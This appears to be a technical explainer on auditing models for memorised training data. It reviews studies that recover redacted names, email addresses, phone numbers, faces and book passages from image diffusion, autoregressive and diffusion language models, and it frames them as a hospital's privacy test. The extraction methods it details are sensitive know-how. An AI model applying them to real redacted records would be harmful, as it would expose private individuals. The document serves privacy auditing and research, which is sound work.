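| Model | Duplicates removed before training | Template copies | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 45 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 21 | 4 |
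| DeepFloyd | Yes | 15 | 2 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 8 | 2 |

Webster writes that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, but the table lists four. The counts also aren't rates, because Webster tested the last two models only on prompts already selected with Stable Diffusion 1. Even so, removing duplicates seems to have reduced exact copying much more than template copying, probably because duplicate detection can miss templates.

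If X-rays share a printed border, as in the sampling plan's example, a model could restore a hidden border perfectly without revealing anything about a patient. The tester should therefore score the parts that images share separately from the parts unique to each image.

The foreground-background measure from *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* automates a similar distinction. A segmentation program first separates the main subject from the background in the output and in a training image. The measure then compares the whole pictures, the subjects and the backgrounds, using a score called MS-SSIM that considers brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. It assigns the first label that fits:

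- an exact copy, if the whole pictures match
- a foreground copy, if only the subjects match well enough
- a background copy, if only the backgrounds do
- no copy, if nothing does

The researchers chose MS-SSIM partly for speed. MS-SSIM took 24 seconds to compare one output with 500 training images, while SSCD took more than five minutes. But SSCD was better at distinguishing partial copies from images that weren't copies, so the hospital might use MS-SSIM for a first pass and SSCD for the uncertain cases.

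In a masking test, the visible part of the image matches the original because the sampler inserts it, so the labels apply only to the hidden part. Suppose the mask covers a patient's face and some of the wall behind it. A model that restores the wall but invents the face has made a background copy, which is much less harmful than restoring the face and inventing the wall. The distinction also matters after a developer tries to remove memorized images from a model, because partial copies can survive.

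A restoration may also match a training image other than the one the tester masked. The same researchers generated 20 pictures for each prompt, and the outputs from a single prompt matched as many as 17 different training images. A tester who compares each restoration only with its own original would miss such copies. If a model fills the hole in patient A's photograph with patient B's face, it has exposed B's face without recovering A's. The tester should search the rest of the training set for matches and report them separately.

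### Masked faces and identity

A restored face can identify someone even if it isn't a copy of any photograph. Vora and colleagues tested for this with models trained on two collections of celebrity and news photographs. They hid all of a face except a few features, such as the eyes or mouth. They then generated 100 restorations with different masks and random noise, sorted them into ten groups and took one representative from each.

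An attempt counted as successful if at least one of the ten representatives was "visually correlated" with a training image. The best model succeeded on 91.6% of the faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs. The criterion is loose because it has no stated numerical threshold, and ten representatives have many chances to resemble one of several thousand training faces.

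The grouping also relied on the features that the masks left visible, so a tight group doesn't show that the model filled in the hidden part the same way each time. Vora and colleagues don't give a matching success rate for people outside the training data, so it's unclear how much of the 91.6% success rate came from memory.

A stricter version would keep some patients out of the training data entirely, not just some of their photographs. The hospital could have the model restore the masked faces of 200 patients in the training data and 200 who were never in it, then use a face recognition program to compare each restoration with a different photograph of the same patient. The program will make some false matches, and the visible features alone may be enough to produce others. The match rate for the held-out patients shows how often matches occur for these reasons, and a higher rate for the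 training patients is evidence that the model learned their faces.

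## Recovering redacted text from autoregressive language models

Redacted text usually has words on both sides of the gap, but an autoregressive language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. A tester can get around this by having the model use the text before the gap to suggest answers, then measuring how well each answer fits the text after it. These models may leak more than diffusion language models. When Luo and colleagues gave both kinds only the text before a personal identifier, the autoregressive models reproduced more identifiers from their training data.

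### Sampling candidates and ranking them

Early attacks simply continued the text up to the gap and took the most likely answer. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, added the text after the gap:

1. If the text has other gaps, fill them with a public model that reads in both directions.
2. Give the tested model the text before the target gap and sample 64 continuations.
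3. Run a program that recognizes names, and collect the names in those continuations.
4. Put each name into the gap and calculate the perplexity of the whole text.
5. Answer with the name that gives the lowest perplexity.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token | tokens before it))

The text before the gap is the same for every candidate, so only two factors differ: how likely the name is after that text, and how likely the remaining words are after the name. In the earlier example, "Please call Dr ____ at the Leeds clinic before Friday", two candidates might have these invented probabilities:

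| Candidate | Name, given the words before | Words after, given the name | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 0.02 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Okafor | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |

Given only the text before the redaction, Smith is 20 times as likely as Okafor. When the rest of the sentence is included, Okafor is five times as likely as Smith, perhaps because the model has learned that a Dr Okafor works in Leeds.

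Lukas and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare providers. The table gives the share of hidden personal names that the second-largest version restored:

| Training text | Continue the text only | Sample and rank |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights cases | 5.8% | 18.3% |
| Enron emails | 1.8% | 12.7% |
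| Yelp healthcare reviews | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The new method uses the words after the gap, but it also considers up to 64 answers instead of one, which may account for some of the improvement. The researchers left out names that the model predicted correctly before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this can hide real leaks, for example when a private person has the same name as a famous actor.

When the right name was among the candidates, the ranking put it first about 70% of the time. Most failures therefore happened because the model never generated the name. A name with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample has only a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples.

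An attacker who already has a list of possible names avoids this problem. Given 100 names that included the right one, the attack on the same model identified it in 70% of the court cases, 50% of the emails and 28% of the reviews. With 500 names, the rates were 51%, 34% and 16%. Someone with a redacted hospital letter and a list of that week's appointments would be in a similar position.

A tester who has the original letter can measure both kinds of attack. One run ranks only the names the model suggested, and another adds the right name to the list. If the model fails only in the first run, it may still help an attacker who already has a list of candidate names.

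### How many tries a restoration takes

An attacker can also ask repeatedly and check each answer, for example by dialing the number. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) introduced the (n, p) definition in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, and Luo and colleagues later extended it to masks. In the original version, the tester gives the model the prefix of a training text, and the model must reproduce the suffix.

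As before, q is the chance of success in one try and p is the required chance of at least one success. Solving the earlier condition for n gives the number of tries needed:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

| Chance per try (q) | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 46,050 |

A tester with access to the model's probabilities can run the model once over the complete text and multiply the probabilities of the suffix tokens, instead of making thousands of tries. If a hidden phone number has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.25, q is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 texts by generating 1,000 continuations for each, and the results matched. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes the same test.

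The value of q depends on the sampling settings. With top-k sampling, the model samples only from the k most likely tokens at each step. If k is 40 and the next digit of the phone number ranks 41st, the model will never produce the number, however often the attacker asks. The tester should therefore use the deployed system's settings and report them.

### Why one greedy answer understates the risk

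Many published memorization rates come from a single greedy answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. This can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model gives a surname's first token a 0.55 probability of being "Har" and a 0.45 probability of being "Hol". After "Har", the most likely ending gives "Harris", with probability 0.3. After "Hol", the most likely ending gives "Holloway", with probability 0.95. Greedy decoding always produces "Harris", which has an overall probability of 0.17, and never "Holloway", which ordinary sampling would produce 43% of the time.

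Hayes and colleagues found a training passage that Pythia 12B, a research model with public training data, could reproduce through sampling but not greedy decoding. The greedy continuation matched the first 36 tokens of the passage's 50-token suffix. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and did not return to the original text. With top-k sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

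The next test used 10,000 emails from the training data. With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes, but 9.04% were extractable with enough tries. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Comparing greedy rates can also rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of tries.

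A greedy rate can also exaggerate what an ordinary user would see. If a text counts as extractable only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 tries per email to match its greedy rate. Strict limits on repeated queries therefore reduce the risk, at least from attackers who can't spread their queries over many accounts.

A model given thousands of tries is also more likely to produce the right text by chance. Hayes and colleagues compared the training emails with 10,000 emails that weren't in the training data. After 500,000 tries, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of having appeared in the output, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. Lucky guesses are much more likely for short secrets. A model that guesses four-digit codes at random has a 37% chance of producing the right one within 4,603 tries.

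### Personal details in a fine-tuned model

Furukawa and Oprea tested the situation of the hospital in the threat statement, in which a developer fine-tunes a general model on a modest set of private records. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and the answers to them, then had a language model extend each exchange with tasks that require personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor. All the added details were synthetic, so the original model couldn't have learned which city or email address belonged to which person. Each invented person appeared in about 2.7 medical or 2.5 legal conversations on average.

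They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and tried to recover each person's city, email address and date of birth. The attacker could see token probabilities and had one of the six levels of knowledge described earlier.

Their search method, COVA, keeps several hundred partial answers and extends them all, so that an answer with an unlikely beginning isn't discarded too early. It then corrects for answers that the model favors whoever the question is about:

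score = log p(answer | prompt about the person) − log p(answer | generic prompt)

The generic prompt for a date of birth is simply "The date of birth is". With invented probabilities, the correction might work like this for a city:

| City | Prompt about the person | Generic prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| Gainesville | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |

Chicago is a more likely answer than Gainesville when the prompt includes the person's name, but it is even more likely when the name is removed. Gainesville scores higher because including the name makes it 20 times as likely.

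Furukawa and Oprea corrected only the top 10 cities and the top 20 dates. They didn't correct email addresses, because an address depends so much on the person's name that a generic prompt is a poor comparison. The city results exclude New York City and Los Angeles, for the reason given earlier.

The table shows how often the right answer was among the 50 best candidates:

| Detail | Medical, name only | Medical, redacted record | Legal, name only | Legal, redacted record |
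|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 15.74% | 23.48% | 35.95% | 35.45% |
| Email address | 15.85% | 19.93% | 14.88% | 20.08% |
| Date of birth | 0.19% | 2.47% | 0.39% | 1.45% |

The generic-prompt correction can't have affected these figures, because it only reorders answers within the top 10 or 20. The wider search does matter. Given only the name, standard beam search found 10.07% of the medical email addresses, while top-k sampling found 4.03%, only about a quarter as many as COVA did.

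Allowing 50 candidates is generous. When only the top five counted, the medical results with the name alone fell to 2.48% for cities, 4.64% for email addresses and 0.10% for dates of birth. Allowing 50 is reasonable for email addresses, because an attacker can write to all of them, but a list of 50 possible cities is much less useful.

Much of this success didn't come from fine-tuning. Given only the name, the original model already had the right city among its 50 candidates 11.08% of the time and the right email address 7.88% of the time. Fine-tuning raised these rates by 4.66 and 7.97 percentage points. The researchers treat this increase as evidence of memorization. But without a test of the same prompts on held-out people, part of it could be general learning, such as which cities are common in the data and how the synthetic email addresses are built.

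The results for different prompts also suggest some general learning. One prompt imitated the format of the medical records but replaced the person's symptoms with a generic complaint, such as a headache. Averaged by person, this prompt recovered 22.30% of cities, so it was almost as useful as the person's own redacted record, which recovered 22.63%. The original model recovered about 8% with either prompt.

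Dates of birth were hard to recover. A list of 50 random dates from an 80-year span would include the right one about 0.17% of the time, so the 0.19% for the medical data is no better than chance. Adding details such as the person's age raised the rate to 1.46%. But anyone who knows a person's exact age can do better without a model, because 50 different dates from the 12 months that fit that age have about a 14% chance of including the date of birth. A tester should therefore also try using such facts to filter the model's ranked guesses, as an attacker could.

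The redacted-record figures aren't an upper limit either, because Furukawa and Oprea used only the part of the training answer before the hidden detail. Ranking the candidates by how well they fit the rest of the answer, as Lukas and colleagues did, might recover more.

Leakage generally increased with model size. When the prompt included a summary of the person's problem, fine-tuning lowered the share of email addresses that were among the top five candidates by 0.6 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model, but raised it by 4.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also leaked after it was fine-tuned through its public interface. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the share of email addresses that were among its 50 candidates rose from 5.45% to 13.18%.

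The effect of repetition is less clear. Lukas and colleagues found that a name occurring twice as often in the training data appeared about twice as often in the model's output. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent relationship, but few details in their study were repeated often, and their attack had to connect each detail to the right person. The hospital therefore can't assume that a phone number that appears in only two letters is safe. Neither study establishes how easily phone numbers in particular can be extracted from a fine-tuned model, so the hospital needs its own test.

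### Long passages from books

A redaction can also hide whole paragraphs. The best evidence on long passages comes from books, because researchers know that several open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trained on Books3, a pirated collection. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3.

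They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard for 50 tokens, since it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is then

coverage = characters inside at least one extracted passage / all characters in the book

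The table gives the coverage of two novels at stricter thresholds. All three models trained on both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% or more | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Most of the models memorized little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of a few popular books. A low average over many documents can therefore hide a document that the model has almost entirely memorized.

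The researchers ran the same test where the model could not have memorized the book. On four books published after the Llama models were trained, the only passages that passed the threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, which hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible.

Longer prompts revealed more text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A hospital testing whether a model can restore a redacted paragraph should therefore give it as much of the letter before that paragraph as an attacker would have.

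Coverage doesn't directly measure the recovery of a redacted passage, however, because each new prompt contains the book's true text. If a redaction hides 500 tokens, an attacker has no true text from inside the gap to prompt with, so the model has to continue from its own output. Even if it has a 50% chance of getting each block of 50 tokens right when the preceding text is correct, its chance of getting all ten right is only 1 in 1,024.

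Some language models have memorized certain books well enough to reproduce them almost in full. Researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and supplied chapter headings when it would otherwise have stopped. Continuing from its own output, the model generated almost the entire first Harry Potter novel, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as an extreme case. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that a deployed commercial model can also reproduce whole books almost word for word.

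### Near matches and false matches

An exact-match test misses passages that a model reproduces with small changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of all the close versions they find. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text. Including two close versions raised the total to 35.8%.

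The researchers calculate that estimating this total reliably by sampling can take about 100,000 samples when the probability is near 0.1%. Their method instead keeps the 20 or so most likely partial continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. This takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples and gives a lower bound, since the search may miss other close versions. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, the method raised the share of passages that counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

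Near matches are a sensible standard for a hidden paragraph, but a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. For phone numbers, the tester should ignore spacing and punctuation and require every digit to match.

Too loose a matching standard creates false matches. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticizes the study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for counting matches of only five words. That study prompted fine-tuned models with detailed summaries of book excerpts and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. For a book with 300 excerpts, the procedure generates 30,000 outputs, totaling about 100 times the book's length, and counts five-word matches anywhere in the book. A phrase like "two cups on the table" can easily appear by chance or because the summary suggests it.

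Cooper accepts that the study also found genuine copying, including passages of hundreds of words, but argues that the study can't support the coverage figures without tests on text the models never saw. A match usually has to be at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, to be convincing. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) formally defines when a match is valid evidence of extraction.

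A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so a match could be a lucky guess, and the evidence has to come from held-out numbers. For a hidden paragraph, the hospital can use the 50-token minimum. If its prompts include a summary of the paragraph, it should also give the same prompts to a model that never trained on the letter, because the summary may supply some of the matching words.

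## Recovering redacted text from diffusion language models

A diffusion language model can directly use the words on both sides of a redaction, so the closest text counterpart of image inpainting is to mask the redacted words and let the model fill them in. This is simpler than image inpainting because the visible words stay unchanged, while an image sampler has to add noise to the visible pixels at every step.

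### The infilling test

Wang and Asokan call this test infilling extraction. The tester starts with a training text x of n tokens and a mask m, a list of n zeros and ones with a 1 for each token to hide. The tester replaces the hidden tokens with mask symbols, the model fills them, and the text counts as extracted if

g(x masked by m) = x

Here g is the model together with its decoding settings, such as the number of steps, so the result depends on the mask and the settings as well as the model.

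To see how much the mask matters, Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B for five epochs (complete passes over the data) on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. They drew 5,000 snippets of 100 tokens from these texts and always left 50 tokens visible, in five different layouts. The table gives the averages over five training runs of LLaDA:

| Layout | Visible tokens | Snippets restored exactly | Hidden tokens restored |
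|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | The first 50 | 0.18% | 5.14% |
| Suffix | The last 50 | 0.17% | 5.28% |
| Edge | The first 25 and the last 25 | 0.41% | 8.28% |
| Middle | The middle 50 | 0.12% | 8.08% |
| Random | 50 scattered tokens | 0.37% | 56.22% |

With the same amount of visible text, the model restored only about 20 snippets in 5,000 with the edge layout, but that was more than twice the 9 it restored with the prefix layout. Dream restored fewer, but it also did best with the edge layout (0.14%, against 0.04% for prefix). A redaction in the middle of a letter leaves text on both sides, as in the edge layout, so a test that shows the model only the text before the gap would miss some of what the model can restore.

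Fine-tuning small adapters instead of all the weights didn't reduce copying here. LLaDA restored 0.72% of snippets in the edge layout after adapter training, although this training also used a higher learning rate.

### Token accuracy and exact recovery

With random masks, LLaDA filled in 56% of the hidden tokens correctly but restored only 0.37% of the snippets. Most of those correct tokens are easy to guess from the visible words. For example, any competent model can fill in "United States" between "the" and "of America".

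If every hidden token had an independent 56% chance of being right, the model would get all 50 right about 3 times in 10 trillion. The model must therefore have been far more accurate than average on the snippets it restored, because it had memorized them or because they were unusually predictable. Average token accuracy doesn't show how many such snippets there are. For example, token accuracy is nearly the same for the edge and middle layouts, but the model restored more than three times as many snippets with the edge layout.

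Token accuracy is even more misleading for phone numbers. Before any fine-tuning on the emails described below, Dream correctly filled in 42% of the tokens in hidden phone numbers but got only 0.1% of the whole numbers right. Separators and common area codes could account for many of the correct tokens. Wang and Asokan treat token accuracy as only a loose indicator of risk and rely on exact recovery, which is the right choice for the hospital too.

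### Hiding only the identifier

For a redacted copy, the most relevant version is targeted infilling, in which the tester masks only the sensitive detail. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned both models for five epochs on 10,000 emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed. They then tested 2,000 snippets with email addresses and 450 with phone numbers:

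| Model | Hidden detail | Exact, before fine-tuning | Exact, after fine-tuning | At most two tokens wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Email address | 1.4% | 40.5% | 47.3% |
| LLaDA-8B | Phone number | 0.3% | 28.9% | 41.3% |
| Dream-7B | Email address | 2.1% | 10.8% | 27.0% |
| Dream-7B | Phone number | 0.1% | 35.8% | 47.9% |

A near miss can help an attacker who can check guesses, even though it isn't a restoration. If one digit of a ten-digit number is wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, there are only 90 other numbers to try.

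These rates are much higher than those for the layouts that hide half the snippet. In the edge layout, LLaDA recovered 6.3% of email addresses, compared with 2.0% in the prefix layout. Targeted infilling makes the task easier because the model sees nearly all the context and has only a few tokens to fill, in a space of exactly the right length.

The targeted results come from one greedy answer per snippet, so an attacker who samples many answers might exceed them.

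### How much of the recovery is memory

The comparison with the models before fine-tuning rules out general knowledge of English as the main explanation, but the model could still be using Enron's address format to guess an employee's address from a name in the visible text.

Wang and Asokan did test held-out Enron emails in the other layouts. In the edge layout, LLaDA recovered 6.33% of the addresses in the training emails and 0.11% of those in the held-out emails. For phone numbers, the figures were 4.56% and 0.05%. These differences are strong evidence of memorization. But Wang and Asokan report no held-out results for targeted infilling, which leaves more clues visible, so it's unclear how much of the 40.5% recovery rate comes from guessing. The same uncertainty applies to the phone results, although a full phone number is harder to guess from a name.

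Luo and colleagues used a weaker control in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. They compared Enron emails with spam from another collection and found that their fine-tuned models gave the Enron text higher probabilities. A model that has learned the style of Enron's business emails would give higher probabilities even to Enron emails it had never seen.

With enough varied training data, a model can become as good at restoring unseen text as it is at restoring its training text. Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, trained small models on different amounts of text from a public benchmark. They replaced some tokens with random ones, rather than masking them, and had the models restore the originals. Models with little training data restored their training text perfectly and failed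 on unseen text. As the amount of data grew, recovery fell for the training text and rose for the unseen text until the two rates were the same. Larger models needed more data to reach this point.

A model's confidence doesn't show whether it memorized a text. Pham and colleagues found that correctly restored tokens usually had near-zero entropy, meaning the model put almost all its probability on one answer. Models that had stopped memorizing still predicted some tokens with this much certainty, perhaps because those tokens were function words or parts of common idioms.

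The original model, before fine-tuning, is more useful as a reference. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) uses it to decide whether a text was in the fine-tuning data. The method masks the positions where the original model is least confident and measures how much better the fine-tuned model restores them. Across six kinds of text, the average AUC was 0.902 for LLaDA and 0.942 for Dream. Without the original model, it fell to 0.609 and 0.638, not far above guessing.

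The method needs only three model runs per text, so the hospital could use it to screen all its letters and then test the highest-scoring ones more thoroughly.

### Why more steps help

A diffusion language model can fill all the masks at once or a few at a time, and taking more steps usually makes exact recovery more likely. Suppose a model has memorized two email addresses that fit a gap equally well, ana.lopez and ben.wright, where ana.lopez is correct and each name is one token.

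If the model samples both tokens in one step, it chooses them independently. It picks "ana" half the time and "lopez" half the time, so it produces the right address a quarter of the time and a mixture such as ana.wright half the time. If it fills the first name in one step and the surname in the next, the surname can depend on the first name. The model then produces the right address half the time and never mixes the two.

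In general, the chance of an exact restoration in one try is

q = product over all hidden tokens of p(correct token | visible text and correct tokens filled in earlier steps)

Luo and colleagues prove that taking more steps can't lower q under two conditions:

- Additional correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to restore.
- The model fills the tokens in the same order, and the longer procedure only divides the steps of the shorter one into smaller steps.

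This holds because, with smaller steps, each token has at least as many correct tokens before it, so by the first condition its factor in the product is at least as large.

The first condition is an assumption that can fail. For example, a model may associate a clinic with Dr Okafor, but once "Jane" is in place, it may favor "Smith" because Jane Smith is a more common name. The second condition can also fail in practice. LLaDA usually fixes its most confident predictions first, so changing the number of steps can change the order in which it fixes them.

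Experiments nevertheless support the general result. Luo and colleagues took 200 masked texts that their 1.1-billion-parameter model could sometimes restore in a single step, and tried each 10,000 times with 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps and with one step per token. The typical success rate rose with the number of steps. They also gave LLaDA 3,000 prompts from Enron emails and counted the email addresses that it had at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 tries. There were 9 such addresses when it filled all the tokens at once, and 179 when it filled one per step.

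### Order and other decoding settings

Luo and colleagues describe autoregressive decoding as the limiting case, because it fills one token at a time, and suggest that it is the upper limit for exact recovery. This suggestion goes further than the theorem, which compares numbers of steps for a fixed order and doesn't show that left to right is the best order.

Wang and Asokan's results suggest that left to right is often not the best order for filling in redacted text. LLaDA can divide a text into blocks and finish each one before starting the next. Small blocks make it work almost from left to right, while large blocks let it start with the tokens it predicts most confidently, wherever they are. It recovered more email addresses with large blocks. It also recovered considerably more when it kept the most confident predictions at each step instead of random ones.

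Temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, mattered less. Below a temperature of 1, recovery changed little, and greedy decoding was best in three of the four layouts tested. Recovery rose for about the first 30 steps of a run and then leveled off. Wang and Asokan suggest that the model's mistakes accumulate and become misleading context for the remaining tokens.

A developer might run a deployed model with few steps for speed, which also hides some of what the model has memorized. This offers little protection if an attacker has the weights and can choose the settings. The hospital should therefore test both its deployed settings and the slowest setting, which generates one token per step.

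### Do diffusion language models leak less?

The two studies seem to disagree about this, mainly because they give the models different context. Luo and colleagues made the closest comparison, training a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same tokenizer and training setup. They then fine-tuned both for one epoch on Enron emails.

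Each prompt contained the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number, and nothing after it. An address or number counted as extractable if the model had at least a 50% chance of producing it in 10,000 tries, which requires a success rate of about 0.007% per try. Of 3,000 email addresses, 16 were extractable from the diffusion model and 213 from the autoregressive one. For phone numbers, the counts were 0 and 5.

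LLaDA recovered 179 email addresses, close to the smaller autoregressive model's 213, but LLaDA has seven times as many parameters and was trained on about 150 times as much text before the Enron fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues suggest that training explains part of the difference. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from all the text before it, which is also the task in the test. A diffusion model trains on random masks and rarely has to do this. LLaDA's training draws the share of hidden tokens uniformly from 0 to 1, so the chance that a particular run of k tokens is completely hidden is about 1/(k + 1). That is about one pass in six for a five-token phone number and one in 51 for the last 50 tokens of a text. Even when those 50 tokens are all hidden, some of the earlier text usually is too.

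Wang and Asokan argue that a test with only the preceding text understates the risk from diffusion models, because it withholds context that they can use. They compared their two models with LLaMA 2 7B, an autoregressive model from Meta, after similar fine-tuning on Enron. The table gives the share of email addresses recovered:

| Method | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the preceding text, one greedy answer | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
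| Sample 16 answers and rank them using the following text | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
| Fill in the masked address, one greedy answer | Not applicable | 40.5% | 10.8% |

When given only the preceding text, LLaMA 2 leaks more than twice as much as LLaDA, which is consistent with Luo and colleagues' results. With infilling, LLaDA leaks more than LLaMA 2 does with greedy decoding. But LLaMA 2 again leaks more than LLaDA when it also uses the following text, through the sample-and-rank method described in the previous section.

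The last comparison isn't entirely even. LLaMA 2 had 16 tries at each address and LLaDA had one, but LLaDA's masks revealed the length of the address. Wang and Asokan didn't combine infilling with repeated sampling, which might raise LLaDA's rate. The three models also differ in their original training data.

On this evidence, autoregressive models still leak more email addresses than diffusion models after similar fine-tuning, but the gap is much smaller than the prefix tests suggest. The choice of model matters less to the hospital than the fact that either kind can restore a large share of the addresses in its fine-tuning data.

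### Recovering prompts from responses

A diffusion language model can fill a gap at the beginning of a text, so an attacker can also give it an answer and ask for the question. Wang and Asokan tested this by fine-tuning both models on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses from Tulu 3, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They tested 1,000 pairs in which the prompt and the response were both short.

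Given the prompt, LLaDA reproduced the exact response 10.3% of the time and Dream 10.6%. Given the response, they reproduced the exact prompt 3.4% and 1.8% of the time, respectively. Some prompts are easy to guess from their responses, and the study reports no held-out pairs for this test, so these figures may include correct guesses as well as memorized text.

If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its patients' conversations with a chatbot and later publishes only the chatbot's replies, someone could use the model to recover some of the patients' questions. Patients describe their symptoms in their questions, so a question can be more sensitive than the reply.

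Wang and Asokan write that this leak is structurally impossible in autoregressive models, which seems too strong. An autoregressive model can't fill in the prompt directly, but an attacker with a list of possible prompts could still rank them by how likely each makes the response. Wang and Asokan also suggest that an attacker could recover the prompt behind a deployed model's answer, but they tested only conversations that the models had trained on.

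### Earlier tests on BERT and T5

Before large diffusion language models existed, researchers tried to recover private details from models that fill masks, mostly without success. They usually targeted BERT, a 2018 Google model that uses the context on both sides of a mask but that developers rarely use to write text.

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) retrained BERT on hospital notes about 27,906 patients, after replacing the redacted names with invented ones. They then gave the model a short sentence containing a patient's name, with the medical condition masked. For diagnosis codes, the model ranked the patient's real conditions above others with an AUC of 0.614. Ranking conditions only by how common they were gave an AUC of 0.926.

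One reason may be that only 0.3% of the sentences contained a patient's last name. Lehman and colleagues also trained a version only on sentences that stated a patient's name and one of that patient's conditions. For conditions taken from the text of the notes, the AUC rose to 0.784, but ranking by frequency still did better, at 0.933.

*Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?* (Vakili and Dalianis, 2021) used better sampling methods to generate more fluent text from the same kind of model, but the text did not reliably reveal patient information. When a generated sentence contained a patient's name, it included one of that patient's conditions about 25% of the time and a condition the patient didn't have about 28% of the time.

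Vakili and Dalianis also describe an early redacted-copy test from 2020, in which Nakamura and colleagues trained BERT on original clinical notes, then measured the probability it gave to patients' real names in the same notes. The probabilities were small, and they concluded that BERT resisted the attack. But even a small probability can matter if an attacker can try many times.

Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022) report a third negative result in *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*. They found that BERT produced no more names and other details from the Enron emails after fine-tuning on them than before. The explanation is simpler here, because they had fine-tuned BERT to sort emails into categories, which doesn't require it to predict hidden words. To generate text, they attached an output layer from the original model. The result is therefore weak evidence about a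 model that learns to fill masks in private text.

Models that fill masks can memorize their original training data, too. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested T5, a family of Google models that learn to restore deleted pieces of text. The test hid 15% of the tokens in each training text and required the model to restore them all. The 3-billion-parameter version succeeded on 3.5% of texts that occurred 100 times in its training data. GPT-Neo 2.7B, an autoregressive model of similar size, was instead given the start of each text and reproduced the continuation for 53.6% of texts that occurred 100 times in its own training data.

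Some of T5's successes were not meaningful leaks. Texts repeated 138 to 158 times were easier to restore than texts repeated 159 to 196 times, because many in the first group were mostly blank space.

LLaDA is more than 70 times the size of the smaller BERT model, and Wang and Asokan fine-tuned it to fill masks in the same emails they tested. Either difference could explain why they succeeded where the BERT studies failed, and no study has separated their effects.

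### Memorization created by fine-tuning

The main limitation of the 40.5% result is that it measures memorization Wang and Asokan caused by training LLaDA and Dream for five passes over 10,000 emails. They couldn't test what the released models had memorized from their original training data, because that data isn't public. A model that makes one pass over billions of documents may memorize a much smaller share of them.

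The experiments in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* support this caution. Small text diffusion models first learned general patterns and only later began to copy their training text. The number of training steps before copying was proportional to the size of the training set, as it was for image models.

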